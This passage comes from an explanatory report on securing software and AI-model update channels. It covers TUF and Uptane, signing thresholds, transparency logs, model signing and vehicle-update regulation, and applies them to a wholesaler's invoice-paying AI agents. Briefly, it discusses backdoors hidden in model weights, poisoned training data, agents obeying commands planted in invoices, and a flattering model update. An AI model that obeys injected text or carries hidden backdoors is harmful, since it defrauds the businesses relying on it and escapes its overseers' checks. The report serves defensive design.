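1. It fetches any new root lists, one at a time and in order. A threshold of the old root keys and a threshold of the new ones must have signed each list.
2. It fetches the timestamp and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
3. If the timestamp points to a new snapshot, it fetches the snapshot and checks that its hash matches the one in the timestamp. It also checks the signatures and confirms that no version number has gone down.
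4. It fetches the targets list and checks that the version is the one the snapshot names and that enough targets keys have signed it.
5. It downloads the update file and compares its size and hash with the targets list.

If any check fails, the laptop stops updating and keeps its current software. An expired list therefore does less damage than an expired lease, because the agent continues to work.

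The first step also helps devices that have been switched off for a long time. The 12 laptops left in the wholesaler's cupboard could work through the numbered root lists until they reached the current keys.

### What each stolen key is worth

Samuel and colleagues worked out what a thief could do with different sets of keys. They assumed that the thief could also answer the receiver's requests, for instance by controlling its connection:

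| Keys stolen | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until another list expires |
| Snapshot | Nothing yet |
| Targets | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Also combine lists that do not belong together |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malware |
| Root | Everything, by appointing new keys for the other roles |

Suppose the wholesaler's timestamp expires after a day, its snapshot after two weeks and its other lists later. Someone who controls a laptop's connection can hide an update for at most a day, after which the laptop will detect the expired timestamp. A thief who also has the timestamp key can keep signing new timestamps, but the snapshot will still expire within two weeks.

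The targets keys need the strongest protection after the root keys. If the operator keeps the timestamp and snapshot keys on one server, as Samuel and colleagues expected some projects to do, a thief who breaks into that server gets both and then needs only the targets keys to send malicious updates to every user.

If a thief has fewer root keys than the threshold, the remaining holders can replace the stolen keys remotely. Once the thief has enough keys to meet the threshold, the specification offers no secure way to recover through the update channel. It advises assuming that the attackers have taken over the affected machines.

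A sound design can also fail because of errors in the code. A security advisory republished by Vulners reports that versions of TUF's Go implementation before 0.3.0 checked for rollbacks incorrectly, so an attacker could make receivers install old software. Even with their keys set up correctly, users of those versions lacked one of TUF's main protections.

### Uptane: separating what is approved from who gets it

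TUF gives everyone the same signed lists, but two cars of the same model may need different software because they contain different parts. A car has many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), that run things like the brakes and door locks. Having people with offline keys sign separate instructions for every car would be slow and expensive. A server with an online key could do it instantly, but anyone who broke into the server could install malware on all the cars.

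Kuppusamy, DeLong and Cappos (2018), in *Uptane*, describe a version of TUF that deals with this by using two repositories. The image repository holds all the approved software, and people sign its targets lists with offline keys. The director repository is an automated service with online keys that chooses which of the approved files each car should install. Under the Uptane standard, an update goes as follows:

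1. The car's primary, the ECU that handles updates, sends the director a signed report of the software on each ECU.
2. The director chooses files that work together and signs instructions for that car.
3. The primary fetches the signed lists from both repositories. It accepts a file only if the hash and size are the same in both.
4. The primary passes the files and lists to the other ECUs. With full verification, an ECU repeats the comparison between the repositories. With partial verification, it checks the file only against the director's list.

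Partial verification exists because some ECUs are too slow to check more than one signature. The choice matters when an attacker has taken several parts of the system:

| What the attacker controls | ECUs with full verification | ECUs with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| The car's connection | Can block updates | Can block updates |
| The director | Can order genuine files that do not work together | Can order genuine files that do not work together |
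| The director and the car's primary | Can order genuine files that do not work together | Can install malware |
| The director, the image repository's online keys and a supplier's offline keys | Can install malware on that supplier's ECUs | Can install malware on that supplier's ECUs |

Keeping the director's keys in a hardware module would do little to change this, since an intruder on the server could still use the module to sign, as an intruder did at Red Hat in 2008.

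Kuppusamy and colleagues also point out that a thief with a supplier's keys could get round the division by signing a malicious file and sending it to the carmaker as a normal delivery. The carmaker would then put the file in both repositories itself. The researchers suggest that the two companies read the hashes to each other on a video call, which would reveal a file that the supplier's real staff had never made.

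Recovering from a takeover of the director is expensive. Uptane's deployment guide advises carmakers to consider calling every vehicle in to a dealer, because ECUs with partial verification have no secure way to change keys remotely and because someone should inspect the cars anyway.

The wholesaler could use the same division for its agents. Its IT department would sign a few approved instruction files with an offline key, and the online console would be used only to choose which file each laptop gets. A thief who got into the console could no longer add a sentence about where to send payments, only give clerks the wrong approved file, perhaps one with a higher limit for flagging invoices. However, the finance manager could no longer change the limit from her desk in a minute.

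### How many signatures?

A threshold guards against theft but makes it easier for absence or loss to block an update. If *n* people each hold a key, *k* of them must sign, and a thief gets each key independently with probability *p*, then

probability of a breach = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys from *n*. For two of three keys and *p* = 5%, a breach needs exactly two stolen keys or all three:

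3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

If all three holders must sign, the chance that an attacker has enough keys is 0.05³ = 0.0125%. But if each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, the same rule prevents signing whenever any of them is away, which is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.26% of the time. A two-of-three rule prevents signing only when at least two are away, which is 0.725% of the time.

| Signatures required | Chance of a breach | Share of the time signing is blocked |
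|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.26% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.048% | 1.40% |
| 5 of 8 | 0.0015% | 0.037% |

The last two rows are Uptane's examples for the targets and root keys of the image repository. A breach and blocked signing are both less likely with five of eight than with two of three, but the company has to find eight trustworthy people and keep their keys apart. Samuel and colleagues thought two of two was a reasonable minimum for a small project. By the same arithmetic, two of two cuts the risk of a breach to 0.25% but blocks signing 9.75% of the time. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a guide to a commercial device-update service, sets a threshold of two for production releases.

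### When the keys are not independent

These figures hold only if losing one key makes it no more likely that the others are lost. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single event exposes all three keys. The chance of a breach then becomes:

two of three: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725 = 1.72%

all three: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 = 1.01%

Requiring more signatures adds little safety when most of the risk comes from a shared weakness. Without the shared event, requiring all three signatures is 58 times safer than requiring two. With it, requiring all three is only 1.7 times safer and still blocks signing far more often.

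Several keys offer less protection if they share a weakness. That weakness may be a person, such as an administrator who maintains all three key holders' laptops. It may also be hardware or software. An attacker may be able to guess every key made with the same faulty random number generator, so Samuel and colleagues recommend different types of key, made with different software. Keys stored in the same place can also be stolen together. Uptane's guide accepts a single key for each of the director's online roles, because an attacker who takes over the server would get all the keys on it anyway.

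A threshold can fail without a stolen key if the approvers all rely on the same supplier. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. The thieves had tampered with the wallet supplier's web interface so that it showed the approvers a normal transfer while they signed a different one.

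AI updates have a similar problem even when nobody tampers with anything. A person who approves new weights signs a hash, which contains no information about how the model behaves. If three people sign because they all read the same test report, their approvals are not independent checks. With the flattering GPT-4o update, five approvers would have seen the same good test results as one. Requiring several signatures gives more protection if one of the signers runs different tests, as Anthropic eventually did with Claude Code's word limit.

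### Making a secret update visible

Enough keyholders can still agree, willingly or not, to sign a special version for one customer. A public transparency log makes this harder to hide. A typical log works like this:

1. The developer adds the hash of every release to a public list.
2. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single summary hash remains. The operator signs this summary.
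3. Witnesses, which are independent organisations, check that each new summary only adds to the previous one, and sign it too.
4. The receiver installs an update only if it comes with a proof that its hash is in a summary signed by enough witnesses.

In a log with about a million entries, the proof consists of 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing, or 640 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes. The receiver combines them with the hash of its own file, and the result should match the signed summary. Without witnesses, the operator could show the targeted customer one version of the log and everyone else another.

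With the log, a developer can't send out a bad update without leaving an entry that outsiders can see. The log doesn't block the update, so somebody has to notice that the entry matches no release they know. The log also helps a developer whose key has been stolen, because the thief's releases appear in it.

A developer could avoid a suspicious entry by sending everyone the same file, with code that behaves differently for one person. Dillinger (2016) answers in *Secure software update protocol?* that this gives every user the evidence, so the developer could hardly keep it secret or deny it later. That is a good answer for ordinary programs, since an expert can take a program apart and find the line that checks for a name. It is much weaker for AI, because if the special behaviour is a backdoor in the weights, experts might be unable to find it even though every user has a copy.

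Reproducible builds deal with another gap, between the source code that outsiders can inspect and the program that users install. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. If the developer removes such differences, other people can compile the published code and should get the same hash. Such a rebuild would have exposed the file that attackers swapped into SolarWinds' Orion, provided it started from the clean source. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) combines these ideas by having independent witnesses sign a release only after checking that it follows the developer's policy and that the program matches its source.

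Outsiders cannot repeat the training of a large model in this way, so they have to trust the developer's account of how the weights were produced. They may be able to repeat a later step, such as compressing published weights to fit a smaller computer, if that step has no randomness.

### Signing models and checking hosted ones

Until recently, model files often had no signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that can sign models of any format and size. People from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. According to HiddenLayer, NVIDIA's model catalogue is among the first large collections to adopt the format. Signing matters because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that deploys a model is usually not the team that trained it.

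The signer can use an ordinary pair of keys or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account, gets a certificate that lasts only minutes, and leaves a record of the signature in a public log. The user then checks that the signature belongs to the expected account, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. There is no long-lived signing key to steal, though someone who takes over the account can still sign. The choice of method greatly affects the risk of a secret update, because someone with an ordinary key can sign a special version for one customer without leaving a public trace.

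A valid signature confirms only that a model file is the one its creators signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes it as confirming that the model is exactly what they intended, but they may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out a path towards making both a model and the records about it tamper-proof. Such records could help trace which models used a poisoned data set, but signing a statement about training data does not show that the statement is true.

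Customers of a hosted model have no file to check, so they need evidence from the server. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, has provided such evidence since 2024. A security chip in each server measures the software and signs the result. The phone sends its request only if that software appears in a public log. Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp in April 2025. If the measurement also covered the weights and the system prompt, a developer could not secretly give the wholesaler a different model from everyone else's.

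The customer then depends on the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers with less than $1,000 of equipment extracted the keys that Intel server processors use to sign such measurements. They needed physical access to the server, which an outside thief rarely has. But the company running the servers does have it, and that is the company the customer is trying to check.

### Signing instructions

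The text that guides an agent is often unsigned even when the program is signed. Moltbook's agents followed an unsigned file from a website, and Claude Code's central settings rely on the security of the connection. The TUF specification treats the files it protects as opaque, so they can be text files as well as programs. A developer could therefore put an agent's instructions, skill files and settings under the same four roles as its software.

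The harness would have to check signatures before the text reached the model. A model cannot verify a signature by reading it, and a malicious web page can easily include a false claim that its text is approved.

Signing works well for text that changes rarely, such as a system prompt. It is less useful for an agent that reads new material all day. The wholesaler can sign the rule about checking invoices but not the invoices themselves, and one of them may contain a command that the agent obeys. Signing still helps if the harness allows only signed text to change the agent's permissions.

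### Should stopping need fewer approvals than changing?

Requiring several signatures for every action would also slow the response to an emergency. Mozilla lost time in 2019 because an engineer had to drive to where an offline key was kept. One proposal is therefore to let a single person stop a fleet of agents but require several people to change it. The reasoning is that a change could make the agents do anything, while stopping them would not make them do anything new.

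*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) already splits control in this way. The director can use its online key to blacklist a faulty file without waiting for anyone with an offline key, but an attacker needs other keys too to install malware on an ECU that performs full verification. By default, the director also cannot order an ECU to return to an older version. Blacklisting prevents new installations but does not affect ECUs that already run the faulty file. To stop agents that are already running, an operator would have to withdraw their permissions.

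Using the same three keyholders as before, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed to stop | Chance that a thief can force a false stop | Chance that nobody can order a needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.26% | 0.0125% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |

Requiring one signature instead of two raises the risk of a false stop (the first column) by 13.54 percentage points and lowers the risk of a missed stop by 0.71 points. If the first column covers a year and the operator expects one real emergency that year, one signature is better only if a missed stop would do more than 19 times as much harm as a false one. That might be true for an agent that pays forged invoices, but probably not for one that runs a hospital's alerts.

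This comparison leaves out delay, which is often the best argument for requiring only one signature. If the second person takes 40 minutes to answer the phone at night, an agent that makes one payment a minute will make 40 more payments in the meantime. It also assumes that every thief would use a stolen key to stop the fleet. Many would have no reason to, though a blackmailer or a competitor might.

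False stops can cause harm beyond lost working hours. A thief planning to send the wholesaler forged invoices could first stop the agents that check them, leaving 300 clerks to rush through the backlog by hand. Stopping a fleet of moving cars could block an ambulance. An operator should decide in advance what "stopped" means for each kind of agent, such as parking first or continuing to send alerts, so that the single signature can only put agents into a reasonably safe state.

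The operator can also limit how long an order signed with one key stays in effect. For example, one keyholder could stop payments for an hour, and a second would have to agree to extend the stop. The same key must not be able to order another hour, or a thief could keep the agents stopped indefinitely. But if no other keyholder wakes up in time, a faulty agent will resume work after an hour. Payment agents are safer left stopped until two people approve a restart, since the clerks can pay urgent bills themselves, but automatic resumption may be safer for a hospital's alerts.

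Finally, the rule has to define a stop by its effect. A single signature should be enough only for actions that leave the agent with fewer permissions than it had before. Switching off the check on new bank accounts gives the agent more freedom to pay a thief, and going back to an earlier version may restore a permission or a flaw, so both should need the approvals required for a change.

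## What do vehicle regulators require of remote updates?

A company that decides how many people must sign an update is still checking itself. In most large markets, governments also regulate the updates carmakers send, and their rules are much more detailed than the update requirements in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

### Type approval

Under type approval, a government authority examines a sample of a new vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell the model. If the sample meets the rules on features such as brakes, steering and lights, the manufacturer can build any number of vehicles to the same design. Countries that have joined a UN agreement of 1958 write many of these rules together and recognise each other's approvals. These countries include the EU members, the UK and Japan, but not the United States or China.

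This system suited cars that did not change after they left the factory. A manufacturer that can replace the steering software overnight can turn an approved car into one that no authority has examined. UN Regulation 156 (R156), which addresses this problem, entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). The EU has phased it in since July 2022.

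### Regulation 156

*UN Regulation No. 156* requires a manufacturer to first get a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it prepares, checks, records and sends updates. An authority audits these procedures and tests a vehicle to see whether the manufacturer follows them. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, also interviews people involved, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. If it expires, models that already have approval keep it, so expiry does not stop a fleet the way a lapsed lease stops an agent.

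Before sending an update, the manufacturer has to do roughly the following:

1. It lists the vehicles that should get the update and checks that the update suits their last known hardware and software.
2. It works out which other systems depend on the one it is changing.
3. It assesses whether the update affects an approved system, or adds or changes a function compared with the vehicle that the authority approved.
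4. If the update affects an approval, it goes back to the authority, which may accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for more tests.
5. It records the purpose of the update, the systems affected, the conditions for installing it and confirmation that it passed its tests.

The manufacturer itself makes the judgement in step 3. If it concludes that no approval is affected, it can send the update without asking anyone, though the authority can inspect the records later.

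R156 counts a change of configuration parameters as a software update, so a carmaker could not exempt a file from its update procedures by calling it configuration data. CrowdStrike described its faulty file that way.

The regulation also defines an identifier for approved software, the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, so the identifier for a car's steering software is its R79SWIN. Suppose the steering depends on two control units that run versions 3.1 and 7.0. The manufacturer's register might list the identifier "S-04" with those two versions and a hash of each. An inspector can plug into the car's diagnostic port, read the identifier and look up what should be installed. If a change to the steering software requires a new or extended approval, the identifier has to change, perhaps to "S-05". For a small repair that doesn't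 affect the approval, the manufacturer updates the register but can keep the identifier.

R156 also requires the manufacturer to protect the authenticity and integrity of vehicle updates to "reasonably prevent" tampering. It does not prescribe a method, so a carmaker could use Uptane's two repositories or something much weaker, if the authority accepts it. An update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

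If installing an update while the car is being driven might be dangerous, the manufacturer must make sure that nobody can drive it during the installation. This can leave a car stranded in traffic. In January 2019, the driver of a NIO car started an update in heavy traffic in Beijing, and the car stood on Chang'an Avenue for about an hour. R156 therefore also requires the manufacturer to make sure that the car is in a suitable state before the installation begins.

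Before an update, the vehicle's user must be able to find out its purpose, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded. This requirement does not give the user a right to refuse the update. The definition of "user" also includes employees of a fleet manager and of the manufacturer, so a manufacturer that owns a fleet of driverless taxis could apparently comply by telling only its own staff.

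A more serious gap is that the recovery rule covers only updates that fail to install. Jeep's 2025 update installed properly and then cut the power to moving cars. R156 also does not require a staged rollout, the usual protection against this kind of fault.

### Regulation 155

Regulation 155 (R155) covers cybersecurity. Like R156, it requires a certificate for the manufacturer's procedures and an approval for each vehicle type. The manufacturer must show that it has considered who might attack the vehicle and by what route, whereas R156 covers whether it manages its updates properly. Annex 5 to R155 lists threats the manufacturer must consider, including staff who abuse their access to its servers, theft of the keys that protect updates, and attacks that make the update server unavailable. The list therefore covers most of the ways a central source can fail. The manufacturer must also manage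 risks from its suppliers and keep watching for attacks after it stops making the model.

In April 2026 the UK pointed out a gap in R155, which deals with a manufacturer's suppliers but not with the companies that will operate automated vehicles, which are its customers. The new UN rules on automated driving let an operator end automated driving remotely. This is a useful safety measure, but an attacker who breaks into the operator's computers could send the same command. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, the UK wants manufacturers to assess this risk and tell operators what security their workstations need. The UN expert group on cybersecurity and updates decided in the summer that the proposal needed more work, and did not get to it in September.

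### What changed in 2026

In November 2025, the UN's vehicle forum adopted amendments to R156 by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). The main change makes the RXSWIN compulsory, which was previously optional for manufacturers. A 2024 draft would have let countries phase out the registration of new vehicles without it by 2028. Amendments like these take effect unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025).

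Much of the work in 2026 went into adding the identifier to the separate regulations on braking, steering and other systems. In February OICA, the carmakers' international association, doubted that this would add much (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026)). In September the responsible UN working party carried the proposal over to its next session. It also adopted a clarification of which vehicles R155 covers, and the forum will vote on that clarification in March 2027.

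The experts also disagreed about who should do the checking. Germany reported a case in which one country's authority certified a manufacturer's procedures and another's approved its vehicle, which made it harder to assess the vehicle and enforce the rules. Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority do both. Carmakers and their suppliers replied that a company with approvals from several authorities would then need several certificates for one set of procedures. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the September discussion ended without a consensus. The carmakers' alternative is for authorities to agree to rely on each other's certificates. This would save work, but only if the second authority sees enough of the first one's evidence to notice when a manufacturer ignores its own procedures.

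Two other questions remain open. Germany asked in May who keeps vehicles safe when their manufacturer has gone out of business and can no longer send updates. The expert group, whose new mandate is to run until November 2029, may sort updates into categories. That would help if it let minor repairs through quickly and left authorities more time for changes that affect safety.

### China

China is outside the 1958 agreement but has its own approval system, and it supervises individual updates more closely than R156 requires. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on connected vehicles, under which a manufacturer must file an update with the authorities before sending it. If the update changes technical parameters that the authorities approved, the manufacturer must first get the approval amended. If the update repairs a defect, the manufacturer must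 treat it as a recall.

The national standard GB 44496-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like R156, it requires a certified management system, version records and recovery from failed updates. It gives people in the car more protection than R156 does, because the user must confirm a remote update before it starts and anyone inside must be able to unlock the doors while it runs.

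### The United States

The United States has no type approval. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and they can send updates without prior approval. But if an update repairs a safety defect, federal law treats it as a recall, even if it is installed remotely. The manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, within five working days of determining that it exists, and must also tell the owners.

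In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for an update that helped its cars detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. Tesla had sent the update after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA was concerned that, without a recall, a manufacturer could repair a dangerous fault and leave no public record of the fault or of how well the repair worked.

| | UN rules, as applied in the EU | China | United States |
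|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary update | The manufacturer records its own assessment | The manufacturer files the update with the authorities | No duty to ask or tell the regulator |
| Before a change to something approved | The authority decides whether the approval still holds | The manufacturer gets the approval amended | No approval exists |
| When the update repairs a safety defect | Separate recall rules apply | The manufacturer files a recall | The manufacturer files a recall |
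| The user's part | Notice | Notice and confirmation | Notice of the recall |

Under type approval, outsiders can stop a bad update before it reaches anyone. The American system allows an urgent repair to go out at once, but the regulator sees a problem only after it has occurred in cars on the road.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's robotaxis are the closest thing on the road to a large fleet of AI agents under central control. Waymo owns all the cars and can change the software of any of them, so no separate owner can refuse or forget an update.

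Waymo's first 2026 recall concerned flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping. In response, Waymo limited where and when the cars could drive in bad weather and updated their maps. All of the nearly 3,800 affected cars had these changes by 20 April, four days before Waymo began the recall. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, the final repair was still under development, and the regulator required Waymo to amend its report to describe the repair.

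In June, Waymo issued a recall over freeway construction zones. It again started by restricting freeway driving while its engineers looked for the causes.

The problem with closed lanes returned in the autumn, when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Wilkins (2026), citing the recall notice, reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that a few days later three cars entered lanes that workers had marked off with cones. The update therefore had not solved the problem, though three cases in a few days are too few to show whether it made such errors rarer.

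California then barred Waymo from its freeways. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that together they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and that one still had no fix on 30 November.

Waymo's control of its fleet helps it deliver corrections quickly and widely, but helps much less in making those corrections work. The interim flood measures reached every affected car, which ordinary recalls almost never achieve because some owners do not respond. Waymo could quickly stop its cars from driving in certain conditions, but it needed more than one attempt to get them to recognise a closed lane.

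NHTSA learned most of this from Waymo's own reports, but it can also ask questions when somebody else notices a fault. In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. NHTSA used that count when it emailed Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to ask whether the company had developed a software fix and whether it would stop driving while children travel to and from school. The public would not see an AI agent paying forged invoices inside many companies, so a regulator would need those companies to report incidents.

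California had the bluntest power because it controlled permits. A state cannot rewrite Waymo's software, but it can withdraw permission to use a type of road until the company shows that its cars can handle it. The wholesaler's bank would be using a similar power if it stopped renewing the agents' right to make payments.

### Who controls the supplier?

The rules described so far assume that the manufacturer wants its vehicles to be safe. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, wanted to know what a manufacturer could do if it did not want this. In 2025 it tested a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL.

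The operator Ruter reports in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong had remote access to the bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics, and that somebody could in theory exploit this access to affect the bus. According to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*, the access included management of the battery and power supply, so it could be used to stop the bus. The cameras were not connected to the internet, which ruled out the other danger Ruter had tested for. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates.

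Ruter did not claim that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, or that Ruter's own testers had stopped one remotely. Some later accounts were less precise. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely, and added "in theory" only in the next paragraph.

Yutong answered that it sends updates only with the bus operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the control of the vehicle (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Both accounts could be partly true, since Yutong was describing how it uses the connection and Ruter was describing what the connection might allow. What the connection might allow matters more for a security assessment, because a company that has kept its promise for years can still be hacked or receive an order from its government.

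Ruter found that it could cut the bus off from outside contact and inspect updates before they took effect, because the bus's critical systems were only loosely connected to each other. This resembles the wholesaler's internal update server, though inspecting an update is much harder than delaying it. Ruter said it would set stricter security requirements for the buses it buys in future.

The US Commerce Department excludes some suppliers altogether. A rule it issued in January 2025 bans the import and sale of passenger vehicles from model year 2027 onward if they contain software for automated driving or for connecting to outside networks from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. A similar ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030.

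The department exempts software written before 17 March 2026, provided that no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. This exemption shows how much of the department's concern is about updates. A carmaker can keep old Chinese code if it takes over the maintenance, which removes the supplier's power to change the cars but leaves the carmaker to repair code that its own engineers did not write.

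The US rule is clearer than a technical assessment and much easier to enforce, since a regulator can find out who owns a company more easily than what its code might do. It is also crude, because it keeps out safe products along with dangerous ones and does nothing about hackers who break into American companies, as happened in the SolarWinds and Stryker cases. It covers only passenger vehicles below about 4.5 tonnes, so it would not have applied to Ruter's buses.

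### Do the rules reduce harm?

It is hard to say whether the rules on updates have made vehicles safer. An authority that certifies a manufacturer under R156 checks that it has procedures and follows them, but this does not show how many of its updates go wrong. The expert group's 2026 meetings dealt with identifiers, components and the choice of authority, and measuring results was not on the agenda. A fair test would compare faulty updates on vehicles covered by the rules with those on similar vehicles that were not. The EU introduced R156 in stages, which would help with this comparison, but manufacturers improved their update systems over the same years and had commercial reasons to do so regardless of the rules.

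There is more evidence on recalls by remote update, and the results are mixed. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them an update that checked more strictly whether drivers using its Autopilot system were paying attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after identifying 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. Nobody knows how many crashes would have happened without the update, so these do not show that it was useless, but they do show why a regulator should keep counting crashes after the manufacturer reports that every car has the fix.

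The case for R156 therefore rests mainly on reasoning. A manufacturer that doesn't know which software its cars are running cannot repair them reliably, and one that has to write down what depends on a component is more likely to notice a conflict. These are good reasons to keep records, but weaker reasons to have an authority approve changes in advance, because approval also delays repairs.

### Could similar rules work for AI agents?

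Most of the duties in R156 would make sense for the wholesaler's agents:

| Duty under R156 | Equivalent for the agents | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| List the vehicles an update is for | A list of the 300 laptops, with the model, instructions, harness and permissions of each | Well for a fleet that one company manages, but badly for open-weight models that strangers have downloaded |
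| Give approved software an identifier | One identifier for the whole combination, with a hash of each file | Well for files on the laptops; for a hosted model, the company has to trust the developer |
| Check what depends on the changed part | A check of the tools, instructions and permissions that the new version will work with | Well for programs, but less well for text and weights |
| Recover from a failed update | The old version, or a mode without payments | Well, if the developer still offers the old model |
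| Assess whether an approval still holds | A judgement on whether the new weights behave as the old ones did | Badly |

The identifier would be an improvement on a model name, which covers at most the weights. If one identifier covered the weights, the instructions and the harness, the wholesaler could see that the agents that paid a forged invoice on Tuesday differed from those it had tested on Monday. R156 counts configuration changes as updates, so a new line in a system prompt would also need a record.

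The assessment in the last row is difficult because of the side effects that Pope and colleagues measured. A carmaker that changes the radio can usually show that it has not changed the steering, but a developer that retrains a model to read smudged invoices cannot show in the same way that the model still recognises forgeries. Nearly any update to a model's weights might therefore affect an approved characteristic.

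An authority could instead test the behaviour each time. Suppose it approved the wholesaler's agent on condition that it pays no more than one forged invoice in 1,000. An agent that just fails to meet this condition would get through a test of *n* forgeries without a mistake with probability

0.999ⁿ

This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 2,995, so the authority needs about 3,000 forgeries for reasonable confidence. If the developer updates the model every week, the authority needs about 156,000 a year. The forgeries should also be new, because a developer that has seen the old ones may train the model to catch them. Even with new forgeries, the result holds only for the kinds of forgery tested, as Dubiński and colleagues' experiments showed.

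Self-driving cars also rely on trained models, so vehicle regulators have faced the same problem. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted rules for automated driving that require manufacturers to have audited safety management for the whole life of the system (UN News (2026)). The rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring vehicles in use and on a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Countries still have to put the global version into their own law, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out for the United States. A safety case suits AI agents better than a fixed test because the developer can add evidence as it finds new kinds of failure. But an auditor has to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one, and for large models even the developers often cannot.

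The limits around the model would be easier to approve than the model itself. The authority, or the wholesaler's bank, could approve a rule, enforced by an ordinary program, that no agent pays a new account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. The developer could then change the weights without new approval as long as it recorded the change, released it in stages and reported serious incidents. Removing the rule or giving the agents a new permission would need approval first. New restrictions could take effect immediately, as Waymo's weather limits did, and be reported afterwards.

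This works well for an agent that does harm mainly through its permissions, but it would do little for one that gives medical advice, where the danger is in what the model tells people. There is no good substitute there for judging the weights by their behaviour, and no vehicle regulator has yet found a reliable way to do that.

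## Who can take over or command the central source?

Regulators can restrict what Waymo's cars do, but Waymo still writes the software. Other people may want control of the update channel itself. A government can order the operator to use it, an employee can misuse their access to it, and a leader can try to use it to take power illegally.

Some commands to a central source are legitimate. If a court ordered the wholesaler's model developer to cut off a customer who had been forging invoices, most people who depend on the developer would accept the order, or at least the law behind it. A command can reasonably be called capture if the person giving it exceeds the power that those people accepted in advance, through a law or a contract, uses that power for another purpose, or hides the command so that they can't challenge it. By this test, an official who holds office lawfully can still capture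 a central source.

### The FBI's demand for Apple's signature

In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI found an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but could not safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply a signed version of that software that would disable the erasure and let a computer enter the guesses. The phone's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds per guess, so the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

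The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. It argued that the software would contain the phone's unique number, would run only on that phone, and would never have to leave Apple's premises. Apple replied that Congress had never given courts this power and that one such order would lead to many more. Manhattan's district attorney had already said he had 175 locked phones.

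A thief could not have used the finished software on another phone, because changing the phone's identifying number in the code would have broken Apple's signature. But Apple had the better argument about precedent. Once it had written the software, signing a copy for another phone would have taken little work, so Apple could no longer have called such a request a heavy burden.

The day before the March hearing, the government said an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it withdrew its request because it had got in. In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge had refused a similar order. No higher court settled the question, so a US court might still order a developer to sign a special version of an agent for one customer. A public transparency log would at least reveal that such a version existed.

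### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

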